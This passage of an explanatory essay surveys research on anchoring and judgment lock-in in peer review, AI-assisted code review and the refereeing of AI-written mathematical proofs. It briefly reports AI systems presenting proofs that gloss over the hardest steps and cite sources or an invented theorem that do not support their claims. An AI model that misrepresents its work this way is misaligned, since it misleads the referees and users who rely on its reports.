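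Some reviewers raise a score without believing the paper is better. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who did so just to end the exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. The following year, someone exploited a security flaw and leaked the identities of ICLR authors and reviewers. ICLR (2026) says that reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed and that reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored every score to its value before the rebuttal, so that year has no final scores to study.

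Giving up a first score more readily wouldn't necessarily improve decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the 2025 conference, changing scores in the pattern that real reviewers followed but giving the simulated reviewers no new information. The reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61% to 58%. This ranking is based on the quality that a paper's reviewers perceive in common, which is known in the simulation but not at a real conference. Real replies do contain information, so the simulation shows only the effect of conformity by itself. Its result is consistent with a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which Arbuzov and colleagues also cite. Two independent committees scored the same 882 papers, and discussion barely increased the correlation between their average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

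### Whether the first speaker sways the others

Reviewers also discuss papers among themselves, and whoever speaks first might influence the others. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, another machine learning conference. They chose papers that seemed borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and the most negative one to contribute later. For the rest, they reversed the order. This resembles a test of whether the order of evidence matters, with colleagues' opinions as the evidence.

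Not every reviewer who was asked to start the discussion did so, but the scores given by those who opened it still differed by 1.27 points on a six-point scale between the two groups. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the group with positive openers and 25% in the group with negative openers. The difference isn't significant and is in the opposite direction to herding. The upper end of the 95% interval is an increase in acceptances of only about one percentage point from asking the positive reviewer to start, so this null result is much more precise than Liu's.

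The study doesn't show that reviewers are open-minded. They had all written their own reviews before the discussion, and Stelmakh and colleagues note that attachment to those reviews could have protected them from the influence of the reviewer who opened it. The openers moved only about a fifth to a quarter of the way towards the group's average score. They should have moved further if they considered their colleagues equally reliable, but a reviewer may think her job is to report her own opinion and leave the averaging to the conference.

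Lane and colleagues tested more directly how other people's opinions affect scores, using 369 evaluators of medical research proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other experts. Those who saw lower scores than their own reduced theirs by 0.73 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46. Evaluators who had seen lower scores mostly justified their decisions by discussing the proposal itself, often its weaknesses. Those who had seen higher or similar scores more often cited confidence in their own judgment. One wrote "I stand by my initial score" after seeing a range of scores that included it.

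These evaluators gave up a favourable verdict more readily than an unfavourable one, whereas at ICLR the low scores moved. This may be because the grant evaluators saw only numbers, while ICLR authors argue with reviewers who scored them low and have no reason to correct one who scored them too high. Similarly, nobody writes a rebuttal when the programmer approves a faulty AI-written patch, so the evidence against her verdict has to come from a test or another reviewer.

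## Programmers reviewing code, with and without an AI's comments

Programmers now often review patches alongside an AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) compared AI-written and human-written changes in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written changes received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. People often took part only by steering the agents. When the programmer opens the refund patch, she may therefore find comments already on it and a label marking it as AI-written. She could anchor on either, or on her own opinion of the first file she reads.

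### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect of comments from GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They recruited 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed short Java or Python programs, such as a maze generator and a stopwatch. The researchers had planted 48 flaws across the 12 programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors.

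The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one under each condition, and 18 of the 29 completed all three. In one condition, developers started from scratch. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a fake AI review that listed every planted flaw, which the researchers wrote and ChatGPT rephrased. This condition showed how people would use a tool that missed none of those flaws.

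| | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Fake perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average problems listed at the start | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Average problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of its comments on average. They reported more problems than when they started from scratch, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They didn't find more of the planted flaws, which two outside developers rated as more serious than the other problems. The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, and there was no sign that an AI review saved time. Even when all the comments were correct, the developers had to read each one and check it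 against the code.

Keeping 89% of the comments doesn't by itself show anchoring, because most of them may have been valid, if trivial. The planted flaws are better evidence. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of them on average. If the developers had then found half of the remaining flaws, as people did when working from scratch, their final reviews would have contained:

42% + ½ × 58% = 71%

GPT-4's comments covered only 50% of the flaws, so the developers apparently found about one in seven of those it had missed. This estimate is rough, because it mixes averages with medians and because the missed flaws may have been harder for people too. But at least one was glaring. A number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are in base 16.

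The experiment was also so small that, by its own estimates, GPT-4's review could have done anything from halve to double the odds that a developer reported a given flaw. Reaching 71% would have required the odds to somewhat more than double, so the shortfall is probably real.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers given GPT-4's reviews concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working from scratch. But developers who keep the same GPT-4 comments will overlap on those lines even if they search the rest of the program thoroughly. The researchers also counted the lines developers commented on, not the lines they looked at.

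The developers took at least as long as when they worked from scratch, and they added almost five problems of their own on average. So they hadn't simply stopped looking, as in premature closure, but were more like the chess players who kept searching and missed the better move.

More experienced developers were more confident in their reviews, by about a quarter of a point for every ten years of programming, but they weren't detectably better at finding the planted flaws. They may have overrated their own accuracy, but the estimated effect of experience on finding flaws is too imprecise to tell. Ten more years could have lowered the odds of finding a flaw by 45% or raised them by 30%.

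Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review, which is a form of blinded sequencing. Their experiment gives a good reason to try this, but they didn't test it.

A current model would list more of the flaws than GPT-4 did, so a reviewer who relied on it would miss fewer. Her own contribution would then be to find the few flaws the model missed. The fake perfect review can't show how well people do this, because it left no planted flaws for them to find.

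### One comment from a colleague

A single comment seems to do less harm than a whole review. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) suspected that a visible comment about one kind of bug would make the next reviewer overlook other kinds, but they found no such effect in a test with 85 developers. Instead, the comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they don't usually look for and helped them find it.

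The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A programmer who sees one comment from a colleague about a missing check knows that most of the patch still needs review, while nine comments spread over the whole patch look like a finished review. This explanation is speculative, since the experiments also differed in who had supposedly written the comments. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers one, three or nine correct comments from the same source and counting how many other flaws they found.

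### What an "AI-generated" label changes

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the effect of labelling code as AI-generated from the effect of the code's quality. They planted faults in code that people had written for two open-source projects before October 2021, then labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others.

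People looked at labelled code for longer, but only when it was fairly complex. With the label, a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds took about 5 seconds longer, and a 25-line passage took about 15 seconds longer, an increase of 60%.

The distance the programmers' eyes jumped between fixations didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of thoroughness, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that they had only spent longer on it. That conclusion is too strong, because someone who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length but may understand the code better the second time.

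The extra time may not reflect suspicion either. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review. Some compared the prompt with the code to check that they matched. Reviewers might have done the same with a human colleague's code if it came with an equally precise description. Comparing labels with and without the prompt would separate these explanations.

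Twelve of the 32 participants said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those with more trust in AI expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the project. Those with less trust concentrated on the logic. The label may therefore affect which flaws a reviewer looks for, as well as how hard she looks. If the programmer believes AI's main weakness is style, she may tidy the refund function without checking what happens when an invoice is zero. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't count how many of the planted faults participants found.

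It is sometimes reasonable to judge code differently because an AI wrote it. A game developer in the experiment said that strangely complex code suggests a reason behind it when a person wrote it, but just looks strange when an AI did. Treating the same complexity as stronger evidence of a mistake in AI code is correct if AI models write needlessly complex code more often than people do. It becomes a bias if the developer keeps doing this after the models have improved.

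The label has a less consistent effect on verdicts than on attention. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this question. In the largest, Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed revision came from either a person or an AI and asked whether they would accept it. The label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the label named a machine as the author, though that machine was a bug-repair tool from before the era of language models.

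Labels about human authors show a similar pattern. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students patches labeled as the work of either a senior developer earning $100 an hour or a junior one earning $40. The students distributed their attention differently between the two, but they accepted 54% of the "senior" patches and 57% of the "junior" ones, which was not a significant difference. About 60% of the students said the author's experience didn't influence their verdicts, which seems to have been true on average.

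Programmers report a much larger difference when asked directly. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 19% would block a human-written change and 44% would block an AI-written one.

At least two things could explain the contrast with Singh's result. The same people answered the survey's questions about both kinds of change, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference. Somebody also has to maintain a real change afterwards, unlike a single revision in an experiment. 29% of respondents said that unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. If nobody can explain the refund function when it breaks, approving a faulty version has worse consequences, so the programmer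 can reasonably demand more certainty without believing that AI code is worse.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the respondents also didn't regard AI authorship as an automatic reason to reject a change. They said their willingness to review a change depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with evidence that it worked, and had a person who would answer for it. These reviewers set a higher standard but are still open to evidence.

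### Hiding who wrote the code

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four open-source maintainers. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewed 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one.

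The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Standards may have changed since the original decisions, and the maintainers couldn't run tests as they normally would. Still, experienced reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is acceptable. If a programmer stands by her approval of a patch that a colleague rejects, that alone doesn't show she is locked in.

METR estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests, even after allowing for this disagreement. The maintainers knew from the start that the patches had passed, but this didn't commit them to approving the code, which is mildly reassuring about wrong acceptances. They often objected to the quality of the code, which tests don't measure, but they also found patches that didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

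The maintainers saw many of the problems several times, each time with a patch from a different model. If rejecting one attempt had made them harsher towards the next, their acceptance rate should have fallen from round to round. METR found no such trend. The estimated change was a rise of 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7, so a moderate drift is still possible. The test could also miss effects that cancel out, for example if a poor first patch made the next one look better and a good one made it look worse.

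The experiment hid the source of the patches from all the maintainers, so it can't show whether hiding the source changed their verdicts. Some maintainers may also have guessed the source. METR notes that AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and that a maintainer might remember a human-written patch already in the project.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 28 developers in a 2024 laboratory study could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. Hiding the source may therefore work reasonably well, but disclosing it has benefits. According to Rahman and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that telling participants when code came from a language model made them check it more in some ways and improved their performance.

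Hiding the author's identity is harder when the author is a colleague. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, withheld the author's name in 5,217 reviews by 300 professional engineers at one company. The reviewers could often guess who had written the code. Review times and quality appeared to be about the same with and without the names.

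The main purpose of that trial was fairness. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* that the amount of pushback an author receives varies with all four characteristics. A reviewer can't judge from any of them whether the code works, so she loses nothing by not knowing them. Knowing that an AI wrote the code is different because it can help her anticipate likely mistakes.

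That is a reason to delay the label rather than remove it. The programmer could review the refund patch without knowing its source, record her opinion, and then learn the source and look again for mistakes that AI models tend to make. But if Tang's result holds in ordinary reviews, her first reading will be less careful than it would have been with the label, and she will have to make up for that in the second. A trial could compare showing the label before and after the first reading by counting all the flaws reviewers find.

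### Bugs in the first file and the last

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues examined changes to 138 popular Java projects and found that files nearer the top of the alphabetical list received more comments. They then tested whether a file's position also affects how many bugs people find.

The researchers asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a code change spanning five files, with one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. One bug wrongly denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other, a missing "break" statement, caused the wrong charge for shipping to the United Kingdom. For a random half of the participants, the researchers swapped the positions of these two files by renaming them.

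| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the shipping bug wasn't statistically significant.

Because every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, the figures support a slightly broader conclusion, that position affected which bug people found. Of the 50 people who found exactly one of the two, 34 found the bug in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

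This is a primacy effect, but most participants didn't notice it in themselves: 73% said that position hadn't influenced whether they found the discount bug, and 76% said the same of the shipping bug. Developers are more willing to believe that it happens in general. In a survey reported in *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), 64% of 1,355 developers worried that the usual order of files might make them miss bugs.

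Fregnan and colleagues suggest simple causes for the effect, such as fading attention or an overloaded memory. On average, the first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which fits either cause. The effect isn't evidence that reviewers anchor on their opinion of the first file, because a tired reviewer can miss a bug in the last file without having formed any opinion of the patch.

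Their results also allow a rough check of the anchoring explanation. If a first file that looks clean makes reviewers trust the rest, people who missed its bug should have been less likely to find the bug in the last file. Of the 46 people who missed the first bug, 16 (35%) found the last one, compared with 26 of the 60 (43%) who had found the first. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, and better reviewers would be more likely to find both bugs anyway. So there is fairly good evidence that a file's position matters, but very little evidence that an early good impression is the reason.

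In the same figures, people who found the first bug were no less likely to find the second. This is evidence against the worry that reviewers search less carefully once they have found something, as radiologists may after finding a first abnormality.

A file's position also seems to matter outside the laboratory, though the effect is small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy checked which files in 330,343 changes to 182 open-source projects later needed a bug fix. The share of files that needed one rose from 56.7% for the first file in a change to 61.5% for the thirtieth. But only large changes have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order tends to group similar files together, so some of the difference may be unrelated to reviewers' attention.

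Large changes also spread reviewers' comments more thinly. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by 8.7%, or about 60% for ten more files. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, though the comments may still have been useful, because difficult files probably attract both comments and bugs. Still, many comments on a patch are poor evidence that somebody has examined all of it.

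If a team can tell which files are riskiest, listing them first would be an obvious improvement. Otherwise, a new order only changes which files get neglected. A team that has two people review each patch could give them the files in opposite orders, so that the same file doesn't come last for both.

### When a test fails

None of these experiments reproduces the situation of the programmer reviewing the refund patch, who had a first verdict and then saw a failing test. Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests, and METR's maintainers couldn't run any. Tufano's developers and Yabesi's students could run tests, but the researchers didn't ask for their verdicts both before and after a test failed. Without both verdicts, nobody can calculate a switch rate or tell whether it was too low.

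Programmers reverse some of their decisions about AI code. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers write code with AI help. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 29% of the actions that involved the AI. But they were writing code, not reviewing it, and the figure doesn't show whether they reversed decisions as soon as the evidence justified it.

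Whether seniority affects these reversals is also unknown. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, neither years as a professional developer nor experience with code review predicted who found either bug. That result is about noticing flaws, and a senior engineer could be no better than a junior one at finding the bug in the refund function but more reluctant to withdraw her approval when a test exposes it.

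In a suitable experiment, half of the reviewers would give a verdict after seeing the first two functions, then see the rest of the patch and the failing test. The other half would see everything before giving a verdict. If 30% of the second group approved the faulty patch, and giving an early verdict raised this to 45%, the experiment would need about 160 reviewers in each group, by the formula used earlier for fingerprint errors.

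Testing whether seniority matters would take far more people. If an early verdict affects senior reviewers by 15 percentage points more than junior ones, detecting the difference would take roughly 320 people in each of four groups, or almost 1,300 programmers. Singh's experiment had 385 and Tufano's had 29. Having each person review several patches would reduce the number needed, but reviewers would soon learn to expect a failing test and might withhold approval. Some of the patches should therefore be sound and some of the failing tests wrong, so that a reviewer who keeps her first verdict is sometimes right.

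## Mathematicians refereeing proofs written by AI

The code experiments never recorded a reviewer's verdict both before and after the reviewer saw contrary evidence. An informal example from mathematics came in February 2026, when OpenAI endorsed one of its own AI-written proofs and withdrew the endorsement within a week.

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research as a test and kept the answers encrypted for a short time (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They published the answers early on 14 February, and OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten questions the same day. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six had "a high chance of being correct". His list, quoted in The Sociable, included problem 2.

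Mathematicians pointed almost at once to possible holes in at least one of the six proofs, as Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported. On 20 February, OpenAI reduced the number to five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It now believed that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, and cited the official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community. That commentary, *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (2026), contains the problem setters' own solutions, so experts could now compare OpenAI's proof with one they had good reason to trust.

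This is mild evidence against lock-in, since a company with a commercial interest in the first verdict withdrew it in six days. But OpenAI didn't name its experts or describe the flaw, so the people who approved the proof may have changed their minds, or others may have overruled them. A single reversal also doesn't show how often people stick with a wrong verdict. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the First Proof team never officially verified the February results. A wrong verdict that nobody withdrew would therefore be hard to spot.

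The way OpenAI prepared its entries may have made the first verdict less reliable. For some problems its staff chose the best of several attempts, and for some they asked the model to expand or clarify a proof after experts had commented. Choosing the most convincing proof helps if convincing proofs are usually right, but any wrong proof chosen this way is likely to be unusually persuasive.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

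The second round, in June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists to referee the 39 solutions. (One system produced nothing for one problem.) The editors replaced the systems' names with those of random animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point, but the editors told them to make their own judgments. The editors then combined the reports into one decision per solution.

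| Decision | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few problems that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

Some referees asked where one category ended and the next began. The editors told them to choose minor revisions for a proof with a mathematical gap only if they were so confident another specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that some answers fell on this threshold, so he gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

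The editors' summaries describe few open disagreements. Two referees of one answer to problem 1 differed only over whether it was flawless or needed minor revisions. All three referees of one answer to problem 10 recommended major revisions, although one placed the answer between major revisions and rejection.

The AI's solution to problem 8 cited two sources for a crucial fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it, but they did not treat their belief as a substitute for the missing proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors finally rejected the solution.

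In another case, a referee found one step unclear in an answer to problem 2, but further work showed that it followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. The solution passed with minor revisions, which were needed mainly because it had copied a published argument without credit.

These examples show people continuing to think after a first reaction, but they don't give a switch rate. The June round also can't show whether knowing that a proof comes from an AI makes referees harsher. The animal names hid which system had written each proof, but everyone knew that all 39 came from AI. METR's trial of code review avoided this problem by mixing in human work. *RMA* (2026) describes another grading of AI answers to First Proof problems, with at least three experts per problem, who also saw no system names. They were instructed to disregard style, length and their expectations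 about the source, but they may not have been able to set those expectations aside.

The June referees also read several answers to the same problem, so they could have judged the rest against the first. One referee repeated a complaint about missing citations from a review of "another, similar, AI solution". The complaint was fair both times because the solutions were alike. But a referee who has just rejected three bad answers may expect the fourth to be bad too. The organisers could test this in a later round by giving each referee the answers in a different order.

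Another limitation is that the referees had only two days, whereas Howlett notes that refereeing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. All three referees rated one answer to problem 6 mathematically correct, but one warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". If that proof contains an error, they may not have had time to find it. Translating the 17 passing solutions into Lean would show how many of those verdicts were right.

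### Careful easy steps and missing hard ones

The June referees repeatedly noticed that AI systems worked through the routine parts of an argument carefully but glossed over the hardest steps. Sometimes the AI asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain it. One answer to problem 8 was mostly clear and covered the easy material at length, but dealt with the crucial step in a single vague paragraph. An answer to problem 4 attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the AI had to prove.

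This pattern can encourage early acceptance because careful easy steps are normally a good sign. Suppose a competent human author gets each routine step right 99% of the time, and a careless one 95%. Twenty correct steps in a row then favour the competent author by a likelihood ratio of:

(0.99 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.3

A referee who starts at even odds and treats competence as evidence that a proof is sound should be about 70% confident after reading twenty competent routine steps. But if an AI gets 99% of routine steps right whether or not it can manage the hard one, those twenty steps have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the referee should still be at 50%. If she relies on her experience of human authors, she will be more confident than she should be when she reaches the hard step.

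AI proofs may also contain more of this routine material. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs in the standard English translation average 314 words, while the models' averages ranged from 375 to 702. About 40% of the citations in proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Euclid is very different from modern research, but if models wrote research proofs in a similar way, referees would have more correct lines to read for each difficult one.

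Research on how mathematicians read proofs gives some reason to think they would notice a missing step. In a 2012 eye-tracking study, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock found that mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than undergraduates did, apparently to work out why one line followed from another. Undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features. Moving between lines this way should expose a gap in the reasoning between them, but a false citation is harder to catch because the reader has to look up the source. Inglis and Alcock also found that mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short proof was valid.

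The author's identity affects how closely mathematicians check a proof. In a 2008 study, Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians validate proofs and found that their approach depended partly on whether a student or a mathematician had written the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history by a psychiatrist who describes himself as an outsider to mathematics, recounts how Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. Voevodsky believed that such errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

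Fukui also cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said they first use quick opinions to judge a paper's importance, and have its correctness checked later. A referee may therefore know that colleagues find a result exciting before she has read its proof. The June organisers sensibly told referees to give correctness the greatest weight, and the referees did catch many glossed-over steps. But they were specialists who knew where the difficulty lay. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error in one answer to problem 5, where the AI cited a result as holding everywhere when it held only almost everywhere.

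### When the reference solution is wrong

Graders often have a reference solution, an answer that the person who set the problem believes is correct. In February, reference solutions helped experts withdraw wrong acceptances. They can also cause wrong rejections, because a grader who starts from the reference may treat any different answer as a mistake.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, came close to making this error. They gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics whose numerical answers were hard to guess. The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have failed several more problems than it actually had. The researchers consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

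These specialists had to admit their own mistakes, unlike the reviewers in the peer-review trial, who could blame a technical fault. Their willingness is encouraging, but Chandra and colleagues don't describe how readily each one admitted the mistake, and a mismatch between two numbers is an unusually clear reason to look again. A specialist can recalculate a number, whereas a referee who dislikes the approach of a long proof may never have to reconsider.

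How much a mismatch counts against the AI depends on how good the AI is. Let m be the share of problems that the AI gets right and r the share of reference solutions that are right. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers never coincide, then:

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = m(1 − r) ÷ (1 − mr)

If 90% of the reference solutions are correct, an AI that gets half the problems right is right in only 9% of its disagreements with the reference, while one that gets 95% right is right in 66% of them. A grader who still trusts the reference as much as she did when models were weak is locked in to an old belief about AI.

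Many reference solutions are faulty. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of the failures to a defective question or reference solution, four to the grading software and eight to the model.

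The order of the specialists' checks probably made the model look somewhat better. They examined the question and the reference solution first, and recorded a benchmark error if either was defective. If the model had also reasoned badly on a defective question, that case would not count among the eight. This order is reasonable for repairing a test, but weaker for measuring how often its graders wrongly rejected good work.

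The official solutions to CritPt, another physics test, were unavailable, so the specialists derived their own. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 they had examined. Its published score on all 70 was 32%. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading.

Graders don't always anchor on a reference. In June, all three referees gave the top rating to an answer to problem 5 whose approach differed from the human solution's, and said it proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Three answers to problem 9 also passed using different methods from the human solution. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, instructed its expert graders to give full credit to valid proofs that differed from the reference. It also assigned two experts to each problem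 where possible, with a third to settle disagreements.

A stronger safeguard would apply the principle of linear sequential unmasking. The referee would read the AI's proof, mark the steps she doubted and record a provisional verdict before opening the human solution. She could then use that solution to find problems she had missed, as OpenAI's experts may have done, but it would not have influenced her first reading. Researchers could test this by showing half of the referees the human solution before the AI's proof and the other half after their provisional verdict. The test would need to include both correct proofs that take unfamiliar routes and wrong proofs that resemble the human solution, because anchoring on that solution should make referees more likely to reject the first kind and accept the second.

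### Reading the accusation first

Referees may also start from another AI's opinion. Li and colleagues used an AI judge to look for mistakes in 1,395 proofs of Euclid's propositions, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote over three runs. The judge flagged 29 errors. Two experts then read each flagged proof together with the judge's analysis of what was wrong, and upheld 26 of the 29.

The high rate of agreement could mean that the judge was accurate. It was instructed to presume that a proof was valid, and to report a faulty step only if it fitted one of three defined types of error. But the experts always saw these proofs with the judge's claim that a step was wrong. Someone who reads "this inference is invalid" may go straight to the inference and look for reasons to agree, and may stop considering how a charitable reader would fill the gap.

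The three reversals don't settle which explanation is right. All of them concerned two propositions about square numbers. The human proof also covered cubes, and the judge had treated the AI's omission of cubes as an error, although the propositions didn't mention them. Here again a reference solution caused a wrong rejection, this time by a machine grader. The experts could correct the error by comparing the judge's objection with the proposition. The reversals therefore show that the experts were paying attention, but not that they would have resisted a plausible false claim about a difficult step.

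The experts also checked 18 proofs that the judge had classified as valid alternatives to the human proof. They again saw the judge's report and agreed with all 18 classifications, although they considered four borderline. A prior opinion is most likely to decide the verdict in borderline cases. The two experts also co-authored the study, so they had some interest in finding that its automated judge worked.

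The result would be more informative if half of the experts looked for errors before seeing the judge's report, and if some reports claimed plausible errors in sound proofs. If experts who saw the report first accepted more of these false claims, the difference would be due to the report. The researchers would also need to include proofs that the judge had passed, since checking only the flagged proofs can reveal false alarms but not missed errors.

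An objection to a proof can be mistaken even when the proof is wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a February proof by Google's Aletheia system that contained a well-hidden fatal error. The proof also relied on a convention that specialists accept but that is not true in general. The researchers found that an AI checker was liable to object to the convention and miss the fatal error, so they stated the convention explicitly before testing their own checker. A human referee who stopped at the same objection would be right to reject the proof, but for the wrong reason. If the author then answered her objection, she might accept the proof with the fatal error still in it.

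Sometimes a referee objects to something that isn't in the proof. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of ten proofs that OpenAI published in August. An early review had found what looked like a serious error in a proof about quantum information. The objection made sense for the formula as the reviewer saw it, which might even have had a counterexample. But software had dropped the bar over one symbol while extracting the text from a PDF, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was withdrawn from the public audit after someone checked the typeset original.

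Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a confirmed error from an unresolved gap, an omission that a reader can fill, and incomplete verification. Two reviewers of another August proof found no error, but one wanted minor revisions and the other major ones, because parts of the analysis were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that proof as incompletely verified. A referee who can use this category can record her doubts without committing to a rejection that she may later feel obliged to defend.

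### What a Lean check settles

Lean offers evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's first impression. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. A confident tone or a plausible citation doesn't affect the check. The kernel would reject a proof that relied on Guth's nonexistent theorem unless the author also proved that theorem or openly added it as an assumption.

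Fukui describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. He had written it with Anthropic's Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Within about a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own computers, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library had certified it. Nobody had yet written out the full argument for human readers. Early judgment lock-in had little opportunity to affect the verdict because the verdict didn't depend on a referee reading the proof.

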